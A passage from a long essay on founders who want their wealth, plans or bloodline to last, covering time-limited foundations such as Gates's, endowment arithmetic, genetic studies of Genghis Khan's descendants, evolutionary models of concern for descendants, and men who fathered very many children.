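Some founders avoid these problems by arranging for the foundation to close. Julius Rosenwald, who built up the retailer Sears, required his fund to spend everything within 25 years of his death, and it closed in 1948. Chuck Feeney, who made his money from duty-free shops, gave away about $8 billion, and his foundation shut in 2020.

In 2025 Bill Gates announced that the Gates Foundation will close on 31 December 2045, after spending more than $200 billion. *My new deadline* (Gates, 2025) explains that the foundation's first charter had it closing several decades after the deaths of Gates and Melinda French Gates. He now plans to give it virtually all his wealth. The Associated Press, in *Bill Gates pledges remaining fortune to Gates Foundation* (2025), put the gift at 99% of his fortune, then worth about $107 billion to the foundation. The foundation's 2026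 annual letter, *The road to 2045*, keeps that closing date.

A foundation that plans to close can spend much more each year while it lasts. At a return of 5% after inflation, a fund of $100 billion can pay out $5 billion a year forever, or about $8 billion a year for twenty years before running out. Gates thinks he can reach his goals in that time, including eradicating malaria, which would then need no more funding. He also says he feels confident because he knows the people who will spend the money, and Christiano's problem hardly arises when a founder can still meet the staff.

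Gates still has wishes about the future. He writes that he is determined people won't say "he died rich", a phrase from an essay by Andrew Carnegie. E-International Relations' *The Philanthropy of Bill Gates Should Be Taken with Caution* raises the possibility that he is anxious to secure his legacy. If so, he expects a finished job to preserve his name better than an institution would, and that wish is easier to satisfy.

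### How much money does permanence take?

A school that costs a steady $1 million a year, adjusted for inflation, can run forever on a $20 million endowment that earns 5% after inflation. But teachers' pay tends to rise with the rest of the economy, so suppose the school's costs grow 2% a year faster than prices. The endowment must then reinvest 2 of the 5 percentage points, so it has to start at about $33 million. In general, the starting endowment must equal the yearly cost divided by the gap between the return and the growth in costs. That sum is finite as long as the return is higher than the growth in costs. If costs grow as fast as the return, no endowment is large enough. The fund has to keep growing, but the founder doesn't have to put in more than the starting sum.

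Once the endowment covers the school's costs, extra money provides a reserve against bad years, and the first few million of that reserve matter much more than the next hundred million. A founder with $1 billion could meet the whole cost of such a school with 3% or 4% of the fortune. The wish becomes open-ended only if the founder also wants the school to grow, or wants to endow one purpose after another in perpetuity.

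Most of the founders in this section had enough money, and a lack of it rarely defeated their plans. Franklin's fund stopped lending while it still had cash to lend. Buck's trust ended up in court because it had grown so large, and Girard's relatives fought his will as far as the Supreme Court. A larger endowment gives more people a reason to challenge its terms, and the larger staff needed to run it may move the foundation more quickly from the founder's views toward everyone else's. These founders lacked successors who shared their goals, and a bigger fortune can't buy such successors until someone can copy a loyal trustee exactly.

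## Genghis Khan's descendants and the thinning of kinship

Trusts and foundations suit founders who want a plan to last, but someone who wants as many descendants as possible needs a family that keeps growing after they die. People usually name Genghis Khan, who founded the Mongol Empire in 1206, as the most successful at this. The popular claim that one man in 200 alive today descends from him goes back to a 2003 genetic study, and later work has undermined the claim. Even if it is right, those men have almost certainly inherited nothing from him through the male line except the small Y chromosome.

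### One man in 200

A Y chromosome passes from father to son and changes only through rare copying errors. Geneticists can count the differences between two men's Y chromosomes to estimate how long ago their male lines split.

*The Genetic Legacy of the Mongols* (Zerjal, Xue and colleagues, 2003) compared at least 32 variable sites on the Y chromosomes of 2,123 Asian men. Most men had a unique pattern, and the few shared patterns were generally found within a single population. But one group of nearly identical chromosomes, named the star cluster, appeared in 16 populations between the Pacific and the Caspian Sea. About 8% of the men in that region carried it. If the sample was representative, that is about 16 million men, or 0.5% of men worldwide.

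The Y chromosomes in the cluster differed so little that the men carrying them must have shared a recent male ancestor. He lived about 1,000 years ago (range 700 to 1,300) by one method and about 860 years ago by another, probably in Mongolia, where the cluster is most varied. To reach 8% of men within 34 generations, his male line had to grow 1.36 times as fast as the rest of the population in every generation. Zerjal and colleagues calculated that the odds of this happening by chance were below 1 in 10^237. They proposed that the sons of powerful men inherited their fathers' power, had many children and killed off other families. Natural selection was an unlikely cause because the Y chromosome has few genes.

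The evidence linking the cluster to Genghis Khan is circumstantial, because nobody has found his grave. The cluster's ancestor lived at roughly the right time and place, and the area where the cluster is common closely matches the empire's borders at his death. The one exception is the Hazaras of Pakistan, who live outside those borders. A large proportion of them carry the cluster, and many consider themselves his direct male-line descendants.

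Zerjal and colleagues also considered whether many or most Mongols already carried the cluster when the conquests began. They thought this was unlikely, given the great variety of Y chromosomes in Mongolia today. But their best estimate placed the common ancestor several generations before Genghis Khan's birth, so some of his distant male cousins would have carried the cluster too.

### Older than the empire

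It now seems more likely that ordinary soldiers and settlers carried the cluster across Asia than that Genghis Khan's descendants did. In their *Whole-sequence analysis*, Wei, Yan and colleagues (2018) examined 34 sequenced chromosomes from the cluster and its closest relative, and mapped the lineage across 18,210 people. They dated the common ancestor to about 2,576 years ago, with a range of 1,975 to 3,178 that doesn't overlap with the earlier estimate. The cluster had therefore been spreading for some 1,700 years before Genghis Khan was born. Its distribution also follows the spread of Mongolic-speaking peoples in general.

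Genghis Khan may still have carried the cluster. But if he was one of many carriers, the 16 million men can't all be counted as his descendants.

A 2013 review, *Inferring human history in East Asia from Y chromosomes*, had already noted that the cluster is most common in the Kerey, a tribe in Kazakhstan where 76.5% of men carry it, and considered it unlikely that they got it from Genghis Khan. Balaresque, Poulet and colleagues (2015), in *Y-chromosome descent clusters and male differential reproductive success*, found that young, fast-growing male lines are common among Asia's herding peoples, so a famous conqueror isn't needed to explain one.

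Other candidates for his Y chromosome have their own problems:

- Men in a group of Mongol graves at Tavan Tolgoi, which may belong to the imperial family, carried a lineage now most common in western Eurasia. *Molecular Genealogy of a Mongol Queen's Family* (2016) allows that they may have belonged to families that married into his clan.
- The Khoshut rulers, who may descend from Genghis Khan's brother, carry yet another lineage, according to *Y-chromosomal analysis of clan structure of Kalmyks, the only European Mongol people* (2019).
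- The Töre, a Kazakh clan that claims descent from Genghis Khan, includes men with a fourth lineage, which Zhabagin, Bukayev and colleagues (2024), in *Y-Chromosomal insights into the paternal genealogy of the Kerey tribe*, report from volunteers' test results.

At most one of these can be right. People can benefit from claiming descent from a conqueror whether or not the claim is true, so family tradition is weak evidence on this point.

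The newest evidence comes from tombs in Kazakhstan. According to local tradition, one of them holds the body of Jochi, Genghis Khan's eldest son, who founded the line that ruled the Golden Horde, the north-western part of the empire. A team led by Ayken Askapuli, an anthropologist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, recovered DNA from three men and a woman in four mausoleums and published the results in February 2026. John Hawks, a co-author, describes them on his website in *Genomes from tombs of the Golden Horde, and the Y chromosome*. The man in Jochi's supposed tomb lived after 1300, so he was not Jochi, who died in 1227. Another of the men dates from the 1700s, and all three had Y chromosomes from the star cluster.

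Some of the Golden Horde elite buried in the tombs had the cluster, but no document or inscription proves that these men were Genghis Khan's heirs. Their branch of the cluster is "very rare in modern populations", Askapuli told Live Science in *Far fewer people are related to Genghis Khan than previously assumed*. If Genghis Khan belonged to that branch, his male line has far fewer living members than the popular claim suggests.

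Even DNA from Jochi's remains might not identify Genghis Khan's male lineage, because Jochi may not have been his son. Razib Khan's *Genghis Khan, the Golden Horde and an 842-year-old paternity test* recounts that a rival tribe kidnapped Genghis Khan's wife Börte and gave her to one of its men. She came home heavily pregnant with Jochi, and his younger brother Chagatai doubted that they had the same father.

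### What the Y chromosome leaves out

The rarity of the tomb branch is evidence only about descent through an unbroken line of fathers and sons. A man's daughters don't inherit his Y chromosome, and their sons inherit Y chromosomes from their own fathers. Ten generations after a founder, a male descendant has 1,024 ancestors in the founder's generation, and his Y chromosome comes from only one of them. So Live Science's headline goes too far. Genghis Khan could have very few male-line descendants today and still have hundreds of millions of descendants in total.

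The rest of the genome behaves very differently from the Y chromosome. A child gets half of its DNA from each parent, so a founder's relatedness to a descendant n generations later, through a single line, is

r = (1/2)^n

This is an average, and the actual amount for a distant descendant is usually zero. *How much of your genome do you inherit from a particular ancestor?*, a 2013 essay by the population geneticist Graham Coop, explains why. Parents pass on DNA in long pieces. The 22 ordinary chromosomes you get from your mother are a patchwork of her parents' chromosomes with about 33 joins, so they contain about 55 pieces. Each generation further back adds roughly 33 pieces but doubles the number of ancestors. Ten generations back, there are about 319 pieces to share among 512 ancestors on your mother's side, and more than half of those ancestors contributed none.

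| Generations after the founder | Relatedness | Descendant's ancestors in the founder's generation | Chance of carrying any of the founder's DNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8 | nearly 100% |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 1,024 | about 46% |
| 30 | 1 in 1.07 billion | 1.07 billion | about 1 in 550,000 |

The figures in the last column come from applying Coop's reasoning to the 22 ordinary pairs of chromosomes, assuming that the founder appears only once in the descendant's family tree. Geneticists call everyone in the tree a genealogical ancestor, and anyone in it who contributed some DNA a genetic ancestor. Twenty generations back, a person's tree has about a million places, but the person has DNA from the ancestors in only about 1,300 of them.

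Genghis Khan was born nearly thirty generations ago, so someone who descends from him through one line has a relatedness to him of about one in a billion. In a genome of more than six billion letters, that is about six letters on average. Since DNA is inherited in pieces millions of letters long, nearly all of these descendants have none of his DNA, and one in several hundred thousand has a piece of it.

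Zerjal and colleagues' estimate for the star cluster's founder was much higher. In the simplest models, he would be the source of about 4% of the rest of the region's DNA as well as 8% of its Y chromosomes. Those numbers fit a man who personally fathered 8% of a generation, since his children would get half their DNA from their mothers, but not a line that grew steadily by a factor of 1.36.

In a line like that, the number of men carrying the founder's Y chromosome grows by a factor of 1.36 each generation, relative to everyone else, while each carrier's share of the founder's other DNA halves. Each generation of extra sons therefore adds only 68% as much of that other DNA to the population as the one before. After 34 generations, the founder's Y chromosome is about 35,000 times as common as an ordinary man's, but the rest of his DNA is only about twice as common. This assumes that the men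 marry outside the family and that its daughters have average numbers of children. If cousins marry, the dilution slows, and the people in the Kazakh tombs have signs of cousin marriage in their ancestry.

A dynasty that favours sons can spread its founder's Y chromosome very widely but do little to spread the rest of his genes. A founder who wants many descendants therefore has to decide what counts as a descendant.

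### Everyone's ancestors

The last row of the table gives a billion ancestors, which is more than twice the number of people alive in the year 1200. The same people must therefore fill many of the places in anyone's family tree, and different people's trees must overlap.

The statistician Joseph Chang calculated how quickly a population comes to share ancestors in *Recent common ancestors of all present-day individuals* (1999). If a population stays at N people who choose partners at random, the most recent ancestor of everyone lived about log2(N) generations ago, the number of doublings it takes to get from one person to N. For a million people, that is 20 generations. About 1.77 times as far back, or 35 generations ago, about 80% of the people alive were ancestors of the whole present population, and the rest have no living descendants.

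Real people mostly marry someone who lives nearby, so Douglas Rohde, Steve Olson and Chang simulated a more realistic world in *Modelling the recent common ancestry of all living humans* (2004). They divided it into continents, countries and towns, and let only a few people move between them. With cautious assumptions about migration, the most recent common ancestor of everyone alive today lived around 1400 BC in the simulation, and each person living around 5350 BC was an ancestor of either all of us or none of us. With freer migration, these dates were about AD 55 and 2150 BC.

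These dates depend on migration rates that nobody can measure for most of history, and one group that never mixed with outsiders would push the dates back to before that group became isolated. But a few migrants per generation are enough to connect distant populations, because their descendants marry locally.

DNA supports the idea for more recent times. In *The Geography of Recent Genetic Ancestry across Europe* (2013), Peter Ralph and Coop counted long shared pieces of DNA in 2,257 Europeans and estimated that even people from opposite ends of Europe share millions of genealogical ancestors from the past 1,000 years. Genghis Khan lived too recently to be everyone's ancestor in Rohde's simulations, but he may well be an ancestor of much of Asia's population, whichever Y chromosome he had.

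Sharing the same ancestors doesn't make people equally related to them. Rohde, Olson and Chang point out that a Norwegian today gets most of their ancestry from people who lived in northern Europe, even if their tree also includes everyone in East Asia who left descendants. A founder may be thousands of times less related to people on the far side of the world than to people near home.

### Providing for other people's descendants

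In *Chicago School Individualism versus Sexual Reproduction* (1982), the economist Herman Daly used this mixing to argue against Gary Becker's account of the family. He returned to the argument with the theologian John Cobb in *For the Common Good* (1989). A descendant five generations from now will have 32 ancestors in today's generation, and you are only one of them. You can't know who most of the other 31 are. The further ahead you look, the more people share your interest in a descendant. Daly concluded that the welfare of distant descendants is a public good, something that benefits many people whether or not they paid for it, and that private bequests will provide too little of it.

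Suppose a million founders' families mix completely, the population stays at a million, and $1 invested now gives later generations $10. Each founder values a dollar that goes to a descendant in proportion to relatedness, which averages one millionth. A founder who invests $1 alone values the result at a thousandth of a cent. If all million founders invest $1, the descendants get $10 million, which each founder values at $10. Each founder would still do better by keeping the dollar while the others invest. Amartya Sen described this problem in a 1961 economics article on saving, and Forethought's million galaxy owners face a similar one.

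The example assumes that founders care about descendants in proportion to relatedness. Alan Rogers has estimated how fast concern for descendants fades. A founder who cares fully about every descendant, however distant, has a much stronger reason to pay alone. After enough mixing, that founder's descendants are everybody, so the wish to provide for them leads to the same spending as concern for people in general. In the terms of the argument from abundance, the founder no longer has to choose between providing for descendants and being generous to others.

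The wish for many descendants changes too once everyone is a descendant, because the founder can then gain more only if the whole population grows. Many ordinary parents also become ancestors of everyone, without spending anything on it, as long as their line survives the first few generations.

Daly's argument applies less to the next century. A great-great-grandchild has only 16 ancestors in the founder's generation, and a dynasty trust can name that child and exclude other people's great-great-grandchildren. Property can also pass down a single line of descent while kinship spreads through many. Thellusson's will would have given each third of the land to one male descendant, however many cousins he had.

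Families can also slow the mixing by marrying within their own rank. People buried in the Golden Horde's tombs, mostly about a century after the conquest, were still genetically closer to Mongolians than to local Kazakhs. Much earlier on the same steppe, Scythian elites were more closely related to elites at other burial sites than to the lower-status people at their own, according to the Max Planck Society's *New genomic study uncovers family ties linking Scythian elite burials* (2026). Rich families today also tend to marry each other.

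Such barriers have to be very strict to keep a line separate. If one parent in a hundred comes from outside the group, about 74% of the group's ancestry still goes back to its founders after 30 generations, and about 37% after 100. But every member who marries out starts a line in the wider population, so the founder may become an ancestor of nearly everyone while remaining far more closely related to the people inside the group. If the group also keeps its wealth, a founder who leaves money to it shares the cost and the benefit with the group's other founders, perhaps a few thousand people, and outsiders get very little.

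Distance can stop the mixing altogether if nobody travels between two populations. Reproduction by copying could also stop it, as in Robin Hanson's clans of copied minds. Each member would have a single parent, so relatedness would never halve and the founder would not share descendants with any co-ancestors.

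## Alan Rogers's estimate of how fast concern for descendants fades

Relatedness halves with each generation, and the anthropologist Alan Rogers argued that a founder's concern for descendants probably fades with it. In *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* (Rogers, 1994), he treated patience as a trait shaped by natural selection, like body size, and worked out how much weight people should give to a delayed benefit. Many delayed benefits go to a person's children instead, so his answer is also an estimate of how much people care about their descendants.

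### Why a daughter counts half

Suppose a rare gene makes a mother give up food for her daughter, which lowers the mother's chance of survival by one percentage point and raises the daughter's. The mother carries the gene, and the daughter has a one-half chance of carrying it. If the daughter gains 1.5 points, the gene gains 0.75 of a point through her but loses a full point through the mother, so it dies out. If the daughter gains three points, the gene spreads, and at two points the gain and loss are equal.

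Rogers assumed that natural selection had reached equilibrium, so that no new mutation affecting patience could spread. People should then be indifferent between options that are equally good for their genes. A mother should therefore be indifferent between one unit for herself and two for her daughter.

This works only if mother and daughter have equally many children ahead of them. A woman of 50 will have no more children, so the food may do more for her genes if her 25-year-old daughter eats it. Rogers therefore compared them at the same age. The mother gives something up at 25, and the daughter gets the benefit when she is 25 herself, one generation later. Apart from population growth, only the factor of one half is left, and the yearly discount rate is

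i = ln(2)/T + p

where T is the average age at which mothers give birth and p is the growth rate of the population. T was 28.9 years in Taiwan in 1906, and p was close to zero for nearly all of human history, so the rate is about 2.4% a year. If people can lend and borrow, the market interest rate should settle at the same level, and Rogers thought this agreed reasonably well with real interest rates.

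On this reasoning, a descendant d generations away has a weight of 1/2^d. Rogers pointed out that this would set the weights that Becker and Barro left open in their model of the family. In their notation, a would be one half, and the exponent e would be 0 because a tenth child carries as many of the parent's genes as the first. That is the version of their model in which the wish for more descendants stays strongest as a fortune grows.

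Rogers then dropped the assumption that the mother knows who will receive the benefit, and let it go to whichever living relative (or the mother herself) would make the best use of it. Using birth rates from nineteenth-century Utah and death rates from a standard model table, he calculated that a 20-year-old woman should value a benefit that arrives when she is 40 about 53% as much as an immediate one. Young adults should be the most impatient over short delays. For delays of more than fifty years, people of every age should discount at about 2% a year, because their descendants will usually be the ones to benefit. Changing life expectancy from 20 years to 80 made little difference.

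### Why the 2% does not follow

The economists Arthur Robson and Balázs Szentes admired Rogers's approach but rejected his number. In a 2008 comment with the same title, they pointed out that mothers have children at different ages. A 20-year-old with a newborn daughter would have to save for 20 years to benefit her when she reaches the mother's current age, and a 30-year-old would have to save for 30. In both cases the money must double to make up for the factor of one half, which requires a return of 3.5% a year over 20 years and 2.3% over 30.

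A market can't offer both mothers' break-even rates at once. At 3%, the younger mother's savings grow 1.8 times, so she does better to save nothing for this purpose, while the older mother's grow 2.4 times, so she should save more. A mother's break-even rate is not evidence of the market rate if she doesn't make the transfer. In Robson and Szentes's example, mothers do save for their newborn daughters, but the daughters use the money at a younger age than their mothers were when they saved it. The interest rate then depends on how much survival at each age improves with extra food, so the example doesn't imply a particular figure.

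Their other objection is that Rogers valued a daughter by the number of children she could expect to have, as if all daughters were alike. But a daughter who inherits more is more likely to survive and have children, so she does more to pass on her mother's genes. A mother who followed Rogers's formula would therefore save too little.

Later work hasn't settled how impatience changes with age. Rogers had expected young adults to be more impatient than either children or older people. Chu, Chien and Lee (2008), in *The Evolutionary Theory of Time Preferences and Intergenerational Transfers*, took into account the energy a growing body needs and concluded that impatience is probably high in childhood, low in middle life and high again in old age.

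For dynastic wishes, the halving of relatedness with each generation matters more than the interest rate, and Robson and Szentes kept the one half in their equations. They agreed that relatedness plays an important part in how a mother weighs the present against the future. Their correction suggests, if anything, that concern for a well-provided heir fades more slowly than Rogers thought.

The factor of one half comes from sexual reproduction. The ln(2) in Rogers's formula is minus the logarithm of relatedness. If children were genetic copies of their parents, relatedness would be 1 and the term would be zero, leaving only population growth. Chu and colleagues report the same result for a model with one sex. The economist Robin Hanson (2001) made the point in an email to a discussion list, where someone had asked how a very advanced civilisation would trade computation now against more of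 it later. He wrote that sexual beings should discount by about half per generation and asexual beings not at all. He added that people might instead take control of how their values change and keep the ones they have, in which case selection would no longer determine their values.

### Adding up the generations

Each generation usually has more people in it than the last, which counteracts the halving of the founder's concern for each descendant. The table shows the concern for each descendant multiplied by the number of descendants, with the founder's concern for themselves set to 1.

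| Generation | Concern for each descendant | Total if everyone has 1.6 children | Total if everyone has 2 | Total if everyone has 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.64 | 1 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 0.33 | 1 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 0.11 | 1 | 58 |
| 20 | about 1 in a million | 0.01 | 1 | 3,325 |
| All generations together | | 4 | no limit | no limit |

If each person has two children, the number of descendants doubles each generation while the concern for each one halves. The founder therefore cares as much about the twentieth generation, taken together, as about the first, and the sum over all generations has no limit. With three children each, the total concern for each generation is one and a half times that for the last. The sum is finite only if the weight on each descendant falls faster than the number of descendants rises. If each person has n children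 and the weight on each descendant is multiplied by w every generation, n times w must be below 1 for the sum to be finite.

When everyone has two children, the population stays the same size, and on average each person's genes become neither more nor less common. This is why two children give a total of exactly 1. The total stays at 1 even after a founder's line has mixed with everybody else's, because the relatedness of a million people who are each related to the founder by one millionth still adds up to 1.

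Population growth complicates the case of three children. Rogers's formula adds the growth rate to the discount, because one copy of a gene is a smaller share of a larger population. If every family has three children, the population grows by half each generation, the weight on a child falls from a half to a third, and the total returns to 1. The total then rises only for a family that grows faster than the population. But Rogers thought people inherited their patience from ancestors whose numbers barely grew. If he was right, a founder today still gives each child a weight of a half, and the last column of the table applies.

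If the billionaire's concern for each heir halves with every generation while the number of heirs doubles, the total concern for each generation stays the same. The sum over all generations then has no limit, so the billionaire could spend a whole fortune on 999 generations of family, and would run out of generations to provide for only if the line ended.

### What people give to grandchildren

This arithmetic matters only if people's concern for descendants follows relatedness. If people care about a grandchild a fifth as much as a child, and about a great-grandchild a fifth as much as a grandchild, then their total concern for all their descendants is finite even if everyone has four children.

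Wills suggest that concern for relatives falls steeply as they become more distant. Lecture slides from the University of Minnesota Duluth summarise a study of 1,000 estates in Vancouver, in which 46% of the money went to relatives who share half of the dead person's genes, 8% to those who share a quarter, and less than 1% to those who share an eighth. Each step down in relatedness halves the shared genes but cuts the money to about a sixth or less.

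Relatedness can't be the whole explanation, because children received 38.6% of the money and siblings only 7.9%, although both have a relatedness of one half. A likely reason is that children are younger and have more childbearing ahead. *Human Kin Investment as a Function of Genetic Relatedness and Lineage* (Webster, 2004) notes that the study did not control for age and that custom also strongly influences wills. Grandchildren also usually have living parents. A woman who leaves everything to her son may expect him to look after her grandchildren, so a small share for them is weak evidence that she cares little about them.

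People show more concern for grandchildren in the gifts they make during life. In an American survey reported by Deseret News (2022), a third of grandparents with incomes above $80,000 said they had given more than $10,000 in a year, and 80% of those with incomes below $40,000 had contributed something. Of the better-off, 37% had put money into a college fund. AARP's *The Grandparent Economy* found that 85% of American grandparents spend on gifts, celebrations and treats, 41% on basics such as clothes and nappies, and 23% on education. In Europe, 56% of grandparents look after grandchildren at least occasionally, according to *Does Transition to Retirement Promote Grandchild Care?* (2021).

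These figures show that most grandparents help provide for their grandchildren. They can't show whether a grandchild counts for half as much as a child, because none of them compares what grandparents give with what they spend on their own children.

A child's four grandparents don't give equally, although each has an expected relatedness of about one quarter. Helle, Tanskanen and colleagues (2022) report in *Matrilateral bias of grandparental investment in grandchildren persists* that maternal grandmothers consistently invest the most. The evolutionary explanation is that only a mother's mother can be sure of the relationship, while a father's father has to trust two links of paternity. YouGov found the same pattern when it surveyed Americans about how close they feel to their grandparents and great-grandparents, but it suggests simpler reasons. Women do more of the work of keeping families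 in touch, and they live longer and have children younger, so grandchildren have more time to know them.

Emotional closeness and genetic relatedness are hard to separate, and studies that try have reached different results. Pollet, Roberts and Dunbar (2013), in *Going That Extra Mile*, found that people travel further to see closer kin. Emotional closeness explained the whole effect among distant kin, but people made longer journeys to see parents, children and siblings even after allowing for emotional closeness. *Predictors of Grandparental Investment Decisions in Contemporary Europe* (2014) found that a biological tie makes high investment in a grandchild more likely, independently of the other influences it examined. But in an experiment, *Putting a premium on altruism* (2018) found no clear difference between the amounts South African students would give up for relatives who share a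 half, a quarter or an eighth of their genes. Coall and Hertwig, in *Grandparental investment* (2010), reviewed evolutionary, sociological and economic theories of why grandparents give, and concluded that each explains some of the data but none explains all of it.

If concern for descendants beyond the immediate family depends mostly on closeness, it should drop sharply after the last generation a founder lives to meet. Longer lives have made it common to know one's great-grandchildren, but hardly anyone meets the generation after that. A founder who wants to provide for people 200 years away needs some other motive, such as an idea of the family line, which surveys of grandparents do little to measure.

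### Through the children or directly

In Barro's model, a parent cares about later generations only because the child does. The economists Simone Galperti and Bruno Strulovici call this indirect altruism, as opposed to direct altruism, in which a grandmother also cares about her granddaughter for the granddaughter's own sake. They showed in *A Theory of Intergenerational Altruism* (2017) that direct concern makes the distant future count for far more than one might guess.

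In the simplest version of their model, the founder's welfare is

U0 = u(c0) + g·(a·U1 + a²·U2 + a³·U3 + ...)

where u(c0) is the satisfaction the founder gets from their own consumption, U1, U2 and so on are the total welfare of each later generation, a sets how fast direct concern fades, and g sets how strong it is. As in Barro's model, U1 already includes the child's concern for everyone after them.

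If a = 1/2, as Rogers's halving would suggest, and g = 0.8, the founder's direct concern is 0.4 for a child, 0.2 for a grandchild and 0.1 for a great-grandchild. The grandchild's consumption also makes the child happier, and the founder cares about that too. This adds 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so the grandchild's consumption counts for 0.36 in total.

| Generation | Weight if the founder cares only through the child | Weight with direct concern as well |
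|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.064 | 0.324 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 0.155 |

Direct concern halves with each generation, but after the first generation the total weight falls by only 10% per generation. The two founders treat their children identically, so nobody could tell them apart by watching how they provide for a son or daughter. By the tenth generation, the weights they give their descendants differ by a factor of about 1,500.

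Galperti and Strulovici treat each generation as a single person. If the founder instead applies these weights to every descendant, and each descendant has two children, the total weight grows by 80% a generation. The same halving kept the total constant in Rogers's case, but here the total grows because the founder counts the same descendants several times, once for their own sake and again through everyone in between.

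In the general version of the theory, later generations can raise or lower the founder's welfare only by a limited amount, however many there are and however well they live. This limit follows from Galperti and Strulovici's assumptions about preferences over an endless future, not from observations of people, so it is weak evidence that a real founder would ever feel they had provided enough.

Direct concern for grandchildren also puts founders in conflict with their heirs. In the example, a son weighs his daughter's satisfaction at 0.4 of his own, so he will give up one unit only if she gains at least 2.5. His mother weighs his satisfaction at 0.4 and her granddaughter's at 0.36, so she wants him to give up the unit if the daughter gains a little over 1.1. A mother who cared about her granddaughter only through her son would agree with him and could leave him the money. One who also cares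 directly has a reason to put it in a trust that he can't spend, or in a college fund in the granddaughter's name. The popularity of trusts and college funds is some evidence that people care directly, although tax and doubts about a son's judgement would lead to the same choices.

### Is it right to care less about later generations?

Even if concern for descendants does fade, it may be a mistake to let it. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that the date of an event has no moral importance in itself, so a death in 300 years is as bad as one tomorrow. He took more seriously the argument that people may favour those they have special relations with, such as their own children, and that these ties weaken down the generations. This would be discounting by kinship, though it looks like discounting by time.

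Parfit thought the argument had limits. A government may favour its own citizens when it hands out benefits, but it may not do grave harm to foreigners. Similarly, someone who buries poison that will kill their descendants in 300 years isn't excused by being only distantly related to them. He also thought that the weight given to descendants' interests should level off above zero, since people owe something even to strangers.

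The levelling-off could end dynastic spending. Suppose a founder gives a stranger's welfare a thousandth of the weight of their own. A descendant ten generations away has a relatedness of 1/1,024, which is slightly less. If each person gets the larger of the two weights, the founder has no reason to prefer that descendant to anyone else alive at the time. Dynastic concern would last for nine generations and then merge into concern for people in general. But if kinship adds to the weight a stranger would get, each descendant's extra weight halves every generation while the number of descendants doubles, so the total extra weight never shrinks.

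Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford, defended what he calls discounting for kinship in *The only ethical argument for positive δ?* (2022), where δ is the rate at which people discount future welfare simply for being later. He answered Parfit's objections but acknowledged several limitations. One difficulty is that a founder's great-grandchildren and a neighbour's will be alive at the same time, so no single rate based on dates can fit the founder's relation to both. Mogensen argued that the limitations largely disappear when the whole world decides something together, as it does about climate change, because everyone in the next generation is a child of somebody in this one. His defence therefore applies better to global policy than to a founder who wants to favour one family.

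Whether a private founder can use the argument depends on what makes partiality reasonable. If the reason is a shared life, such as years of caring for a child, partiality can't extend to people the founder will never meet, so it ends after three or four generations. Descent alone could justify partiality forever, but then it is hard to see why a blood relation of one in a billion should matter at all.

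Samuel Scheffler, in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), gave a different account of why people care about those who come after them. He asked readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan but that the earth will be destroyed thirty days after they die. He also imagined, following P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, that everyone has become infertile and humanity will die out with the people now alive. Scheffler conjectured that people in the infertile world would lose interest in much of what they do, from cancer research to writing novels, even though none of them would die early. He concluded that in some ways the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival.

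In a reply printed in the same book, Harry Frankfurt doubted that the loss would be so wide, since music and friendship might matter as much as ever. Scheffler's conjecture is about how people would feel, and nobody can test it directly. If he is right, though, people need others to live after them, but those others don't have to be their descendants. His examples also give no reason to think that twice as many people would meet the need twice as well. A founder without children could be content with such a future, and someone who wants a million descendants wants something else.

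## Men with a hundred children

A few men have fathered dozens or hundreds of children, and their cases are the closest thing to direct evidence about the wish for a large family. The first were rulers with harems. Today a rich man can do it by hiring surrogates, women who carry a child for someone else, or by donating sperm. But each additional heir leaves less for the others, so a father of a hundred may have to choose between having more children and providing well for each.

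### Moulay Ismail's harem

Moulay Ismail ruled Morocco from 1672 to 1727, and the Guinness Book of Records credits him with 888 children. Dorothy Einon argued in 1995 that he was unlikely to have had so many, given how few days a month a woman can conceive and how many pregnancies fail.

Oberzaucher and Grammer (2014), in *The Case of Moulay Ismael*, tested the claim with a computer simulation. They started from Dominique Busnot, a French diplomat who visited Morocco in 1704 and reported that Ismail had 600 sons by four wives and 500 concubines. Busnot also wrote that midwives suffocated the concubines' daughters at birth. Including daughters, Oberzaucher and Grammer put the total at about 1,171 children in 32 years, or one every ten days.

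The simulation gave each of the 504 women a place in her monthly cycle, calculated her chance of conceiving, and excluded her for 18 months if she conceived. It allowed for miscarriages and infant deaths. Oberzaucher and Grammer ran it with three published models of how the chance of conception varies over the cycle. Under these constraints, Ismail needed to have sex an average of 0.83 to 1.63 times a day to have 1,171 children.

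That is possible, but leaves little margin. With intercourse fixed at once a day, only one of the three models could reach 1,171 children, and it relies on wartime data suggesting that rare intercourse can trigger ovulation. The other two produced between about 310 and 805, depending on the assumptions. The simulation can't confirm the figure of 1,171, which comes from one foreign visitor.

They also varied the size of the harem, which bears more directly on whether resources can satisfy the wish for many children. Beyond 65 to 110 women, depending on the model, additional women produced no more children, because the limit was then Ismail's own capacity to father them. A ruler who could afford 500 concubines therefore had at least four times as many as he needed to father as many children as he could. Oberzaucher and Grammer suggest that he may have kept the others partly to deny them to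 rival men.

If Busnot was right about the daughters, Ismail is also a poor example of someone who wanted as many descendants as possible. He could easily have let his daughters live, and they could have had children too.

Fath-Ali Shah, who ruled Iran in the early nineteenth century, is a second case. *The offspring sex ratio at birth*, a study of his harem, accepts historians' figure of 260 children, of whom 159 died before he did, despite his wealth.

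### Two courts, two answers

In 2014 Thai police found nine babies and nine nannies in a Bangkok condominium. The father was Mitsutoki Shigeta, then 24, the son of a Japanese technology billionaire. Dawn's *Japanese tycoon gains custody of 13 children born to Thai surrogates* (2018) reports that a Thai official later counted 19 children, 13 in Thailand and the rest in Cambodia and Japan. WGBH (2018) puts the total at probably 20, including three in India. Shigeta left Thailand, faced no criminal charge, and sued for custody of the 13 children officials had taken into care.

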